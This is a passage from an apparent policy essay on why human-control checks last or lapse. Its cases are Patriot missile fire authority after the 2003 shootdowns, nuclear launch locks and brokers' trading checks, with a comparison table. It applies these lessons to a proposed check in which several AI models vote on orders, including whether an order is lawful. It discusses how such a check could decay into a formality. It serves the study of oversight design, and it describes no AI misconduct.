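The most drastic change after the two American Patriot shootdowns in 2003 was that Patriot units lost their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that the Air Force, which has operational control of the units, now had to give specific approval for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the change in effect "took Patriot out of the fight".

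Of all these cases, this is the most like concurrence. A separate organisation with its own information had to agree before the weapon fired, and no reply counted as a refusal. It is also the clearest case of a military accepting a delay that might be too long for an engagement. The Air Force had good reason to accept it, because its own pilots were in danger. The delay turned out to do no harm, since Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017, but it is unclear whether they survived the heavy missile attacks of the 2026 war with Iran.

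Engineers also added a setting called Weapon Safe, under which the crew must explicitly consent to an engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It replaced the risky improvisation of keeping launchers on standby. The Defense Science Board wanted to go further. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, quote its advice that Patriot should move towards "man-in-the-loop" control.

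A crew's consent is a useful check only if the crew understands what it is consenting to, and the reforms did much less to improve that understanding. The Army's board of inquiry had called Patriot too lethal for crews with so little training. Hawley's team spent five years on the problem and tried out a course built on repeated practice with difficult cases. The course went well, and units were able to buy the extra training equipment. But the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. Around the same time, the Pentagon's chief tester said that operating Patriot took more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

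By 2017 Hawley was more pessimistic. Crews now accepted that the system could be wrong, but mistakes like those of 2003 still happened in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley had warned about most of this in an unpublished 1992 paper, which an Army investigator later said had predicted everything that went wrong in Iraq.

For about 20 years, systems like Patriot had also been required to have "positive human control". According to Hawley, nobody ever clearly defined this requirement, and officials would say a system met it if there was "a warm body" at the controls. A vote among models could become a formality in the same way.

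The changes that lasted were a setting in the software and an approval that another service controlled. Crews needed years of training to develop better judgement, and the Army kept moving its soldiers to other jobs. A vote among models has an advantage here because boredom and staff turnover don't affect software, though they do affect the people who test it.

### Which checks lasted

The table compares the cases on four things that might help a check last.

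| Check | Outcome | Outside authority enforced it | Visible accident came first | Delay was small for the time available | It helped the people who had to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers' checks before 2010 | Many brokers dropped them | No | No | No | Yes, against bad debts |
| Brokers' checks after 2010 | Lasted | Yes, the SEC | No | Yes, once hardware improved | Yes |
| Minuteman locks from 1977 | Lasted | Yes, headquarters over the crews | No | Yes | Yes, crews could rest |
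| Submarine locks from 1997 | Lasted | Yes, the defense secretary | No | Yes, if the message arrives | Not much |
| Two kinds of sensor | Lasted, now under strain | Partly | Yes | Yes for distant launches | Yes, against false alarms |
| Air Force approval for Patriot | Lasted until at least 2017 | Yes, the Air Force | Yes | No | No, it helped pilots |

Enforcement by an outside authority looks like the best predictor of whether a check lasts. Someone above or outside the group that bore the delay enforced nearly every check that lasted, while nobody enforced the checks for the brokers who dropped theirs. The table has only six rows, though, and it probably overrepresents checks that lasted, because a unit that quietly stops doing a check leaves few documents behind.

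An accident helps get a check adopted but is not necessary. The false alarms led to a more careful procedure within months, and the shootdowns changed who could fire a Patriot. But Minuteman missiles and submarines got their locks even though no rogue crew had launched a missile.

People may drop a check even when it adds only a short delay. Traders gave one up to save a third of a millisecond, because their rivals were equally fast. The Air Force kept a check that could take longer than a missile's flight, because after the shootdowns it feared Patriot more than the missiles. Both decisions depended on what the people in charge expected to lose by waiting. This supports the earlier distinction between weapons used against each other in a duel and defences whose deadline depends on the missile's flight.

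A check that helps its users is easier to keep, but the brokers' checks still did not last. Brokers wanted protection from bad debts, but they wanted customers more. Pilots had reason to defend the restrictions on Patriot, which protected them. They would have much less reason to defend the part of the models' vote that judges whether an order is lawful.

Testing that part would require an outside authority that could overrule the person at the top, and none of these cases had one. American nuclear weapons come closest. Two people must agree at almost every step in handling and launching them, but the president can order their use without anyone else's agreement. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed requiring two cabinet members to certify an order for first use of nuclear weapons when the country is not under attack and there is time to ask. Congress has not adopted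 the idea.
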